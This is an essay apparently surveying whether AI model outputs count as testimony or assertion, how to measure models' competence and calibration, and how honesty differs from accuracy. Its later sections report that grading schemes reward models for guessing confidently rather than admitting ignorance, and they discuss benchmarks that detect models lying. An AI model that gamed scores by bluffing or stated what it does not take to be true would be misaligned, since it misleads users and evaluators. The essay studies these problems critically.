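A talking clock has no beliefs, but it is usually right. Freschi suspects that classical Indian authors would have classed ordinary clocks with gestures, as signs from which people infer something. A person sees where the hands are and infers the time. A clock that says "It is eight o'clock" is harder to classify. Freschi compares it with Coady's example of a stranger at a call centre who tells a customer how much she owes. The employee is only reading a figure from a screen, which an answering machine could do equally well. If the employee's words are testimony, it is hard to explain why the machine's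 are not.

One possible difference is that the employee might question a phone bill for a million pounds, but an employee who has stopped paying attention seems to testify just as much as a careful one. Freschi reports that Matthew Dasti counts clocks and similar devices as linguistic communication, though he accepted that this might partly depart from Nyāya.

Jennifer Lackey's cases also weaken the link between testimony and belief. In one, which Freschi retells, a biology teacher believes in creationism but teaches her pupils evolution. She is a reliable witness although she does not believe what she says. In another, a speaker regularly mistakes one kind of animal for another and regularly lies about what she thinks she has seen. These faults cancel out, so when she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse but says it is a deer. Lackey concludes that epistemologists should concentrate "on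 what speakers say, not on what they believe".

Lackey's speakers lack the right beliefs, but their words still depend on the facts. The teacher's lessons follow what biologists have found, and the other woman would have said something different if she had seen a horse. The parrot's words do not depend on what is in the next room. Suppose it knows only "There is a pot" and "There is no pot", and says each half the time, whether or not there is a pot. A hearer who knew this would have no reason to change her mind about the pot, even when the parrot was right.

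The mistaken deceiver is worse than the parrot in this respect. If he usually knows what is in the room and always wants to mislead, his claim that there is a pot is evidence that there isn't one. He differs from Lackey's liar only in how regular his mistakes are. If he were always wrong about the room and always lied about it, people could rely on what he said.

A source doesn't need beliefs if a dependable process connects its words to the facts, but a statement that is true by luck gives no reason to trust the source again. Šekrst uses a similar idea to decide when a model's statements about itself are evidence. She takes two conditions, reference and causation, from the epistemology of testimony. The parrot fails the causation condition because the pot plays no part in causing what the parrot says.

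A model could resemble the clock on one question and the parrot on the next. When the woman with the two medicines reads "There is no known interaction", it matters a great deal to her which one the model resembles in that answer. Philosophers disagree about the separate question of whether either the clock or the parrot can *assert* anything.

### Can a model make assertions?

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots can make assertions. First, being informative is arguably part of what chatbots are for, since people would stop using them if their answers were seldom informative. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with sentences. People object when a chatbot gives a false date in answer to a history question, but not in a short story they requested, which suggests that only the history answer presents the date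 as fact. Third, advanced chatbots often behave as asserters should. They defend their claims when challenged, explain their reasons, and withdraw claims that turn out to have no support.

They then set out four objections that they consider weighty:

- Asserting a sentence requires understanding it, and a system that has dealt only with text may not understand words such as "red" or "sad".
- Assertion requires beliefs and intentions, or at least the capacity for them. Ants whose tracks happened to spell out "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" would have asserted nothing.
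- On many accounts, a speaker must also have intentions about her hearer's state of mind.
- Assertion is governed by norms, and a speaker must stand in the right relation to them.

Butlin and Viebahn base their case on the requirement that the agents an asserter deals with can sanction it. They also require that an asserter's outputs have a descriptive function, so that a false output is a failure. A model that has only learned to predict text does not meet this second requirement, because its outputs function merely to be probable continuations, and a false sentence can be very probable. Further training for correctness can give a model's outputs the function of being true, but such a model still fails the sanction requirement.

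According to Williams and Bayne, this requires that others keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to their doing so, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. A model can meet the first condition, and perhaps the second, since people's ratings shape it during training. To meet the third, it would need interests, which probably means being conscious or caring about something. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to complaints, but nobody would say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it.

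Williams and Bayne object that this argument doesn't explain why chatbots *seem* to make assertions. Even if Butlin and Viebahn are right, the hearer may lose little. She already gets much of what she wants from sanctions with the self-cleaning thermometer, because complaints about its errors make later errors less likely. How often its readings are right doesn't depend on whether recalibration is bad for the thermometer.

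In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen (2026) argues from the third objection and takes no position on whether models have intentions in general. Tiehen begins with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that no system can learn what causes what from correlations alone. For example, church records from Murcia, Spain, show that rain on a given day was 71% more likely if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think drought explains both the prayers and the later rain, but the correlation would be the same if prayer worked.

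According to Tiehen, language models learn only correlations, so they have no grasp of causation. People understand one another's minds through a causal theory, in which beliefs and desires together lead to actions, for example. A model therefore has no concept of belief. To assert that it is raining, a speaker must intend to produce a belief in her hearer, partly by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. Without a concept of belief, a model cannot form this intention, so it can utter sentences but not assert them.

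The main objection is that models pass psychologists' tests for understanding minds. In the best-known test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and a child is asked where Sally will look for it. One researcher found that by June 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 matched six-year-olds on tests of this type. Another team found that it scored 93% on questions with six layers of thoughts about thoughts, while adults scored 82%. Tiehen replies that the models have learned how words like "believe" and "want" occur together, not how beliefs and desires work.

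That reply depends on Pearl's claim, which applies to learning from correlations alone. A model that changes a line of code, runs the program and gets a different result has made an intervention and observed its effect. Developers now train models on many such tasks, so Tiehen's first step is weaker for current models than for those in the tests. The requirement on speakers may also be too strong. Three-year-olds usually fail the marble test, but they still tell their parents things. Tiehen concedes that the argument might not work on other theories of speech, such as one on which a speaker asserts something by expressing a belief, without having to think about anyone's mind.

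Williams and Bayne propose a middle category, proto-assertion, drawing on how children learn to assert. A toddler who points and says "Dog!" is plausibly doing something like asserting, though she can't yet defend the claim or understand what she owes her listener. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because a toddler has interests and feelings but can't give reasons, whereas a chatbot gives reasons fluently but may have no interests. A hearer who knows that both are proto-asserters still doesn't know what she may expect from either.

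Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever would rather revise the theory of assertion, which they suspect is too closely tied to accidental features of human beings. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, similarly observes that theories built around human speakers often seem ill-suited to systems without a similar mental architecture. Williams and Bayne answer that Cappelen and Dever have not supplied the revised theory, so nobody can tell whether it would improve on existing ones. Their complaint is reasonable, because removing enough conditions on assertion would allow almost anything to qualify as asserting.

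### Proxies, instruments and testimony of a lesser kind

If the model asserts nothing, somebody else may be asserting something through it. Philip Nickel, whose proposal Williams and Bayne discuss, compares machines to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but the request is his. This comparison fits a recorded message that a shop closes at six, because the owner chose that sentence and knew what it meant. It fits a model's answer less well, because nobody at the company that built the assistant had considered the woman's two medicines, and the company might reject the answer if it saw it. A company can authorise its sales staff to speak for it without knowing every sentence in advance, but it relies on their judgement to say only what it would endorse.

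Comparing a chatbot to an instrument removes the need for a speaker. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe and suggests that this connects chatbots with the epistemology of scientific instruments. On this approach, a user who plays along with the conversation can still learn from it, much as she can learn the temperature from a thermometer, even though neither the chatbot nor the thermometer literally asserts anything. But a thermometer measures one quantity by a process its makers understand and can test across its whole range. A model answers questions about medicines, trains and Sanskrit grammar, and no single physical process connects its words to all of these.

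Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller think some machine outputs are neither ordinary testimony nor mere readings, and call them quasi-testimony. They pair this with "quasi-trust", which Williams and Bayne explain goes beyond reliance because it rests on what a user thinks she may *demand* of the machine, as well as on predictions from its record. A passenger who hears an automatic announcement that her train leaves from platform two feels let down if it is wrong, not just surprised. People do react this way, but her complaint is against the railway, which suggests that her entitlement comes from the people who run the announcements and not from any special status of the machine.

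Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, is impatient with new categories of this kind and argues that revising concepts does little to answer the questions that matter, such as how a layperson should choose between two AI systems that disagree, and whether she should replace her own judgement with theirs or merely take theirs into account. Philosophers already have theories about how to treat human experts in these situations. Bell therefore proposes to model AI systems as testifiers, reasoning *as if* they were people while accepting that they are not. Scientists use analogies in a similar way when they know that two things are alike in only some respects.

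The method depends on choosing the right similarities. If two pharmacists independently say that a combination is safe, a customer should be more confident than if only one had said so. If two assistants say it and both run on the same model, the second answer may add almost nothing, because any mistake in the model could affect both. Someone who didn't know this and modeled them as two testifiers would put too much weight on their agreement. Bell's approach can be convenient for reasoning about models, but someone must first find out how the models work.

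### What a model inherits from its texts

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) describes how a language model can benefit from corrections made by the people whose texts it learns from. When pharmacologists publish a mistake, others often find it and correct it, and later texts reflect the correction. A model trained on those texts can give better answers than it would have if nobody had checked for mistakes. Reynolds concludes that such a model inherits artifacts of testimonial practice but not testimonial standing, because it takes no responsibility for what it produces.

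The inheritance is valuable only if the writers were correcting one another against the facts. A model could learn the patterns in propaganda just as thoroughly, but propagandists adjust what they write to please an audience or follow a party line. For the same reason, training on people's ratings might make a model better at winning approval without making it more accurate.

Reynolds separates this inherited benefit from a live connection to the facts. If researchers discover a dangerous interaction after training ends, their discovery can affect the model's answer only if it reaches the model another way, such as through a search of a current database. Even then, the search can return only what the database contains, which can include what is known about the two medicines but not how much of either is in the woman's blood. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" means the same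 whether a laboratory instrument or a text-only model produced it, but only the instrument's output would have changed if there had been more lead.

One objection is that a printed drug reference also has no live connection to the facts, yet its entries are testimony. Reynolds can answer that editors took responsibility for those entries, while nobody did for a newly generated sentence. But this answer shows that testimonial standing differs from the ability to correct errors, and a hearer may care more about the ability to correct errors. Reynolds also wants the distinctions to predict which improvements will help with which tasks, but has so far tried the comparison only on simulated data, which cannot show how real systems behave.

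### Who answers for a false statement?

Suppose the woman takes both medicines and becomes ill because the assistant's answer was wrong. Nickel holds that ultimate responsibility for what a machine says lies with people or companies, "or with nobody at all". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had told a passenger that the airline would refund part of a fare after the trip as a bereavement discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

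This seems like the right result, but it doesn't show that the airline had asserted what its chatbot said. A manufacturer can be liable for a faulty thermometer even though neither the thermometer nor the manufacturer told anyone a false temperature. Responsibility can also be hard to divide. The wrong answer about the medicines might come from the model's training, from the pharmacy chain's instructions to it, or from an outdated entry it retrieved from a drug reference. A court could make the pharmacy chain pay and leave it to recover the money from any others responsible.

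*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that speech creates commitments between particular people, and that chatbots therefore produce a different responsibility gap from the ones philosophers usually discuss. Many writers fill the gap by holding a chatbot's owner responsible. But when a pharmacist tells a customer that two medicines are safe together, the customer can ask the pharmacist how she knows and hold her to the answer. If a pharmacy chain's chatbot makes the same claim, it will also give reasons when asked, but those reasons are further outputs that nobody has endorsed. Even if the chain compensated the customer, nobody would have vouched for the claim.

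A company could partly close this gap by making commitments in advance. It might announce that it stands behind any answer about drug interactions that its assistant takes from a named database, and employ a pharmacist to handle challenges. Companies often do the opposite and advise users to check important answers themselves. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* calls for institutions in which people can demand reasons and someone is responsible for errors. Such institutions would help users even if philosophers never agreed whether models make assertions.

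### What depends on the label

If a model's outputs are not testimony, a user loses some of the ways hearers gain warrant from speakers. She has no default right to believe what the model tells her, unless someone can show that this right extends beyond speakers. She cannot take over the model's evidence, as some anti-reductionists think a hearer takes over a speaker's, and the model has not given her its assurance that what it says is true. On the early Nyāya view, she also cannot gain knowledge from the model as an āpta (a trustworthy speaker), because it neither knows the matter nor wants to convey it.

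She can still infer that an answer is probably right from the model's record on similar questions, as she infers the time from a clock that has kept good time. This is the reductionist's approach without the step about what the speaker means. She can also rely on what other people tell her about the model. If the model gives an argument or a calculation that she can follow herself, she can believe the conclusion on that basis, wherever the argument came from. Lackey's two conditions can still guide her.

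Mīmāṃsā philosophers would add another route, because they treated the authorless Veda as valid by default, and some treated even a parrot's words that way. On their view, a user could believe the model until something counted against it. But most users would soon have a reason for doubt, such as an earlier mistake or the company's own warning. The same is true if outputs *are* testimony and an anti-reductionist default applies to them. Whether outputs count as testimony therefore matters much less to someone who has used the model for a month than to someone who knows nothing about it.

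Even if the model cannot testify, it can lead a user to someone who has. If the assistant shows the woman the current drug reference entry for her two medicines, and the entry lists no known interaction, she can rely on the editors' testimony, just as she could if a librarian had found the page for her. If the assistant gives her only the sentence "There is no known interaction", she has no editor to rely on, so her warrant for believing it has to come from what she knows about the assistant.

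## Does the model know the subject, and does it show how sure it is?

If the woman with the two medicines has only the assistant's sentence to go on, she needs to know how good the assistant is at questions like hers. Competence is a source's ability to get a given kind of question right. Nyāya philosophers wanted an āpta to know the specific matter she speaks about. A hearer can't easily confirm that, but a tester with an answer key can count how often a source is right about a class of questions.

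Which model is most reliable on facts depends on the subject. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models in six fields, including health, law and software engineering, and found that models from three different laboratories led in different fields. General ability was a poor guide to factual reliability. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was more reliable on facts than several models that were better at general tasks. A model's skill at mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how well it knows drug interactions.

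Accuracy, the share of all questions that a source answers correctly, is the simplest measure of competence, but it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, where the source declines to answer. A source may also state how confident it is in an answer. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers given at that confidence that are correct.

Two sources with the same accuracy can deserve very different amounts of trust. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, includes a check on whether a model's response fits the description of its subject. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, passed this check 38.8% of the time. But Llama made something up in 30% of cases and declined in the other 31%, while Gemma made something up in nearly 59% and hardly ever declined. When Llama answered, it was right about 56% of the time,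 compared with 40% for Gemma.

Declining to answer can keep a model from misleading people, but a model that declines too often isn't much use. Three other models in the same test, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined about half the questions or more. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that declines should at least tell the user where to find the answer.

### Measuring calibration

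The usual definition of calibration comes from the statistician A. P. Dawid. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) retells his 1982 example. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she says "70%", and likewise for every other figure she uses. It is not enough for her average forecast to match the overall share of rainy days, because it could match even if she were much too confident of rain half the time and much too doubtful the rest.

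Expected calibration error measures how far a source falls short of this. The tester sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between the confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − stated confidence|

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 72 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.18 in the first group and matches it in the second. Each group contains half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.09.

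The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average of a penalty calculated separately for each answer. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and 1 if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, the penalty is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Calibration gap | Brier score |
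|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 72 | 0.18 | 0.234 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Both groups | 200 | 132 | 0.09 | 0.237 |

Oddly, the overconfident group has the better Brier score. The reason is that the score combines calibration with other things, which a standard decomposition separates:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term is the average squared gap, here 0.5 × 0.18² = 0.0162. Uncertainty depends only on how often the source is right overall. With 66% of the answers right, it is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy. The groups were right 72% and 60% of the time, each 6 points from 66%, so resolution is 0.06² = 0.0036. The total is 0.0162 − 0.0036 + 0.2244 = 0.237, as in the table.

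If the assistant instead said "66%" after each of the 200 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of zero, and its Brier score would improve to 0.2244. But its resolution would be zero, because it would no longer separate its better answers from its worse ones. A shop assistant could do something similar if she knew only that nine in ten of the pairs customers ask about have no known interaction. She could tell everyone "No known interaction, and I'm 90% sure" and be perfectly calibrated without looking anything up, but she would also say this about a pair that puts people in hospital.

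A hearer can correct for poor calibration more easily than for poor resolution. If she knows the first assistant's record, she can adjust for its overconfidence by reading "90%" as 72%. This lowers the Brier score to 0.2208, which is better than the score of the source that always gives "66%". She can't improve that source's score in a similar way, because it gives the same number every time.

Calibration, like competence, depends on the subject, so good calibration overall can also hide bad calibration on one subject. Suppose a model gives 100 answers about medicines, each with 80% confidence, and 80 are right. If 50 of the answers are about common medicines and 48 of those are right, then only 32 of the 50 about rare medicines are right. The overall calibration error is zero, but a patient who asks about a rare medicine and trusts the answer at the stated 80% should trust it at only 64%.

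### Why a model guesses instead of abstaining

Kalai and his co-authors, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offer two explanations for hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. The first is about how hallucinations arise in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and the second is about why they survive the later stages.

The first explanation begins with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays the way it can work out a plural from other plurals. Many birthdays appear in the training text only once, perhaps in an obituary, and the share that appear only once is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. (Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen most of her species only once should expect that there are many she hasn't seen.) If 20% of the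 birthdays appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has completed only the first stage of training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

This follows from a more general result. Anyone with a model that produces only valid statements could use it to sort valid statements from invalid ones, so producing them must be at least as hard as sorting them. With some small corrections, the rate of false output is at least twice the rate of sorting mistakes, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Drug interactions are less arbitrary than birthdays, because medicines that the body breaks down in the same way often interfere with one another. But an interaction known from a single case report is more like the birthday in the obituary.

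None of this makes falsehoods inevitable in a finished assistant. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. The question is why further training hasn't made models more like that program.

Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the way people grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model gets the best expected score by guessing whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit. On almost all of these tests, a model that guesses when unsure will score higher than an otherwise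 identical model that always admits it is unsure.

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to tell the model how many. If t is the confidence the tester wants before the model answers, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining still scores zero, so answering is better only if its expected score is positive. Multiplying by 1 − t turns this condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling −pt leaves p > t.

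With t at 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and with t at 0.9 it is 9. (The paper gives 2 points for a t of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure of its answer can expect to gain 0.6 points by answering when the penalty is 1, and to lose 1 point when the penalty is 9. The ideal model would answer the question in the first case and decline it in the second. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by changing t and watching the errors, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

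They also want the instructions to state the threshold. If the instructions leave out the penalty for errors, the right level of caution is unspecified, and no single model can be best for every purpose. The penalty could in principle match the harm an error would do, but that harm varies with the user. Someone settling a bet about a film needs a much lower threshold than someone about to take two pills.

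The mathematics is simple and correct. It is harder to show that grading is the *main* reason assistants guess, because developers also train on people's ratings, and raters may prefer a confident answer for reasons unrelated to any test. A penalty for wrong answers encourages a model to abstain when it is unsure, but it doesn't help if the model is equally sure of its right and wrong answers.

### AA-Omniscience

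Jackson and his co-authors at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, built a test that penalises guessing. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The models answer from memory, without a search tool.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces one of the questions, which asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The instructions tell the model to give just the answer, and to say clearly if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model then grades the reply. For a question about the heat content of coal coke, the correct answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per ton. A reply of "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect,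 and "I'm not certain" as not attempted.

The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. An error therefore subtracts as much as a correct answer adds, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose. That threshold is low for medical advice. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in November 2025, since only three scored above zero.

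Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did *not* answer correctly:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The firm revised the question set in October 2026, replacing questions that had become too easy or that it had already published with new ones. Among leading models that autumn, the rate ranged from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both newer OpenAI models.

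Knowing a lot and admitting ignorance are separate abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest guessing rate of these models, but only Claude Fable 5.2 beats it on accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, against 92% for its predecessor, although its accuracy was only modestly better. Such a large drop with so little new knowledge supports the view that guessing is partly a habit that developers can change. *Jais 3* (2026), the developers' report on a family of models built mainly for Arabic, also supports this view. All six of its models usually abstained when they could not answer correctly, while two of the three leading models in the comparison nearly always guessed.

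Some of the incentives have also started to change. Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives accuracy on this test 10% of the weight in its overall ranking of models, and avoiding hallucination 5%. The firm has also built a version of Humanity's Last Exam that lets a model decline to choose an answer. The original was one of the nine tests that gave no credit for declining.

### From a hallucination rate to the chance that an answer is right

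A model's hallucination rate leaves out the questions it got right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half its answers are false. If two models both have a rate of 50%, but one answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the other only 20, the first gives 10 false answers and the second gives 40.

The first model has 20 questions left over. It gives wrong answers to 10 and declines 10, so 80 of its 90 answers are right, or 89%. The second has 80 left over and gives 40 wrong answers, so only 20 of its 60 answers are right, or 33%. If c is a model's accuracy, h is its hallucination rate, and it gives no partially correct answers, the share of its answers that are right is

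c ÷ (c + h(1 − c))

In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5, at its high setting, had 81%. But Haiku got only 16% of the questions right and GPT-5 got 39%, so by the formula about 42% of the answers Haiku gave were right, compared with about 44% of GPT-5's. These percentages are close because Haiku gave far fewer right answers as well as far fewer wrong ones. A user who saw only the hallucination rates would naturally suppose that Haiku's answers were far more believable.

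The formula gives these figures for three models from autumn 2026. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its published score of 48 and its rate of 50%.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 79% |

Which of these models is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Out of 100 questions, Carbon gets 58 right and about 5 wrong, while Opus gets about 65 right and 17 wrong. If a right answer earns one point, Opus scores higher until the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.6 points, after which Carbon does. With the 9-point penalty that goes with a 90% threshold, Carbon would score about 16 and Opus about −91. That comparison is a little unfair to Opus, which might have declined more questions if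 the models had been told to answer only when they were 90% sure.

These percentages come from questions that the testers chose because models find them hard. Answers to everyday questions are probably right more often, and an assistant that can search may do better still. But Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever a model's search finds nothing conclusive.

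### Words, numbers and internal probabilities

Abstention is a crude signal, since a model either answers or it doesn't. Words such as "probably" allow finer distinctions, but they have no fixed meaning. To find out what a model's "probably" is worth, a tester has to collect the answers that contain it and count how many are right. If 80% of the "probably" answers are right and 81% of the "certainly" answers are, a user learns almost nothing from the choice of word. A model can also express doubt by leaving out details. "Sometime in autumn" is a more cautious answer than "September 30", although it contains no word for uncertainty.

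Stated percentages are easier to check, because a tester can use them directly to calculate calibration error and the Brier score. But a model produces "90%" in the same way as the rest of its text, so the figure may reflect how people usually describe their confidence rather than how likely this answer is to be right. Such figures can also sound absurd in conversation, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a model announcing that it is 1/365 certain of somebody's birthday.

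A language model selects each next piece of text using internal probabilities. These are easy to interpret on a multiple-choice question, because the answer is one letter and the probabilities of A, B, C and D can serve as degrees of confidence. They are harder to interpret when the model answers in its own words. "There is no known interaction" and "These two aren't known to interact" mean the same thing, but the model divides its probability between them and a huge number of other phrasings, so a low probability for one sentence may show only that there are many ways to say it.

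A model can also have excellent internal probabilities and still mislead its user. Suppose it has no information about a man's birthday and gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is the best anyone could do without more evidence. To produce an answer, it still has to pick a date. The user then reads "His birthday is March 7th", which is almost certainly false and leaves out the model's uncertainty.

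Asking a model the same question several times can reveal some of its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Any one of them could have passed for knowledge, but the disagreement showed that the model was guessing. Users can run this test without access to the model's internals. Starting a new conversation each time keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones.

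Disagreement between a model's answers is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of truth. When the same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, though the correct answer is 1. A user who asked twice could easily have got the same wrong number both times. The model processed text in chunks of several letters, so it made much the same mistake every time. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. An assistant that had learned an outdated fact about two medicines would probably repeat it just as consistently.

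The later stages of training can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After the first stage of training, the model's internal probabilities closely matched how often it was right. They matched less well after reinforcement learning, the later training on graded answers. The first stage tends to produce calibration because it penalises a model for giving the wrong probabilities to text. A systematically overconfident model would make better predictions if it lowered its probabilities, so training pushes it to do so.

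Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong grading exerts no such pressure. If answer A is right 60% of the time on questions of some kind, and B the other 40%, a model scores best by always choosing A. Training pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. This may be what happened to GPT-4, but that is one old model on one type of question, and the argument doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general. A developer could encourage honest confidence by rewarding a low Brier score. If the real chance of being right is p and the model states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025 to train models to reason about their uncertainty with rewards that go beyond right and wrong.

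Earlier research that Kalai and colleagues cite found that a model's replies to questions and its internal activity both contain signals that help predict whether it is right. So models often have some usable information about their own reliability, even when the sentences in the finished answer, which are usually all a reader sees, don't convey it.

### Claims about inner states

When an assistant adds "I'm not certain", it makes a claim about itself as well as about the medicines. *The Inconsistency Critique* distinguishes four kinds of claim that a model may make about itself:

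- It may report its limits or how it operates, as in "I don't have access to real-time information".
- It may report a preference or policy, as in "I would prefer not to generate this content".
- It may use the language of feeling, as in "I find this problem interesting".
- It may claim conscious experience, as in "There's something it's like to engage with this material".

Gerol Petruzella observes that people take a model's reports of uncertainty seriously because they are useful, but dismiss its claims about feeling and experience, which would create moral obligations if true. He suspects that people make this distinction because it suits them.

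A better reason for the line is that testers can check some of these claims and not others. They can check whether the answers an assistant marks as unsure are wrong more often. An engineer can check a claim that it cannot search the web. Testers can at least compare a stated preference with what the model does when it has a choice. But they have no known answer to compare with a claim that the model finds a problem interesting, and a good record on medicines doesn't show that such a claim is true.

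This reason for caution applies equally to denials. If no one can check a model's claim to be conscious, no one can check its denial either, so people who reject the claim but quote the denial are inconsistent, as Petruzella alleges. In what he calls the credibility trap, a model's denials may be mere compliance if developers trained it to deny consciousness, and its claims of consciousness or expressions of uncertainty are suspect for the same reason if developers trained it to make them. Šekrst traces the standard denial to example dialogues, which shows that the worry is realistic.

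The trap matters much less for statements of confidence. Developers may well have trained an assistant to say "I'm not certain", but the words are still useful if it says them mainly when it is wrong.

A model can usefully say "I'm not certain" without introspection, that is, without detecting anything about its own state. It may have learned that models usually get questions about obscure birthdays and rare medicines wrong, and hedge whenever it is asked one. Anyone who had learned the same pattern could predict its mistakes as well as it can. One way to test for introspection is to give a second model the same questions and the first model's record, and see which model better predicts the first one's mistakes. If the second does equally well, there is no reason to think the first has special access to itself. The woman with the medicines could still use the first model's warnings, because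 she only wants to know whether the answer is likely to be wrong. But she would learn nothing from a model's statement that it is in pain unless the statement reflected something inside the model.

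## Does the model say what it takes to be true?

A competent pharmacist may know of a drug interaction but deny it to make a sale, leaving her customer no better informed than if she hadn't known about it. Nyāya philosophers therefore required a trustworthy speaker (āpta) to want to convey what she knows, as well as to know it. A language model may not want anything, so the nearest equivalent is sincerity in a thin sense, meaning that what the model asserts agrees with what other evidence shows it to represent as true.

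Insincerity and falsehood can occur separately. Suppose that the medical literature does record an interaction between the woman's two medicines. There are then four possible cases:

| What the assistant takes to be true | What it says | True? | Sincere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a known interaction | "There is a known interaction" | yes | yes |
| There is a known interaction | "There is no known interaction" | no | no |
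| There is no known interaction | "There is no known interaction" | no | yes |
| There is no known interaction | "There is a known interaction" | yes | no |

An accuracy test uses only the third column. Suppose two assistants each get 80 of 100 questions right. The first has wrong information about the other 20, while the second has the right information about all 100 but gives wrong answers to 20 of them. They get the same score, but better drug data would help only the first.

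In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made to get someone to accept it. They distinguish this from inaccuracy, which is having a false belief. They criticize developers for often presenting accuracy tests as tests of honesty, which can make a model seem more honest when it has only learned more facts.

### What "takes to be true" can mean

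The simplest evidence is the answer a model gives when nothing pushes it towards either answer. Ren and colleagues count an answer as a belief only if it stays the same when they repeat the question and fits the model's answers to related questions. This treats belief as a pattern of answers and leaves open whether belief involves anything more. However, a model that has learned to deny something consistently will appear to believe the denial.

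Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple program that learns to read some property from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true. A probe doesn't depend on what the model says, but it may pick up the wrong property. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) mentions earlier research in which probes could detect what a model attributed to different characters in a story. A probe that seems to show what the model takes to be true might therefore show what a character, or most people, would take to be true.

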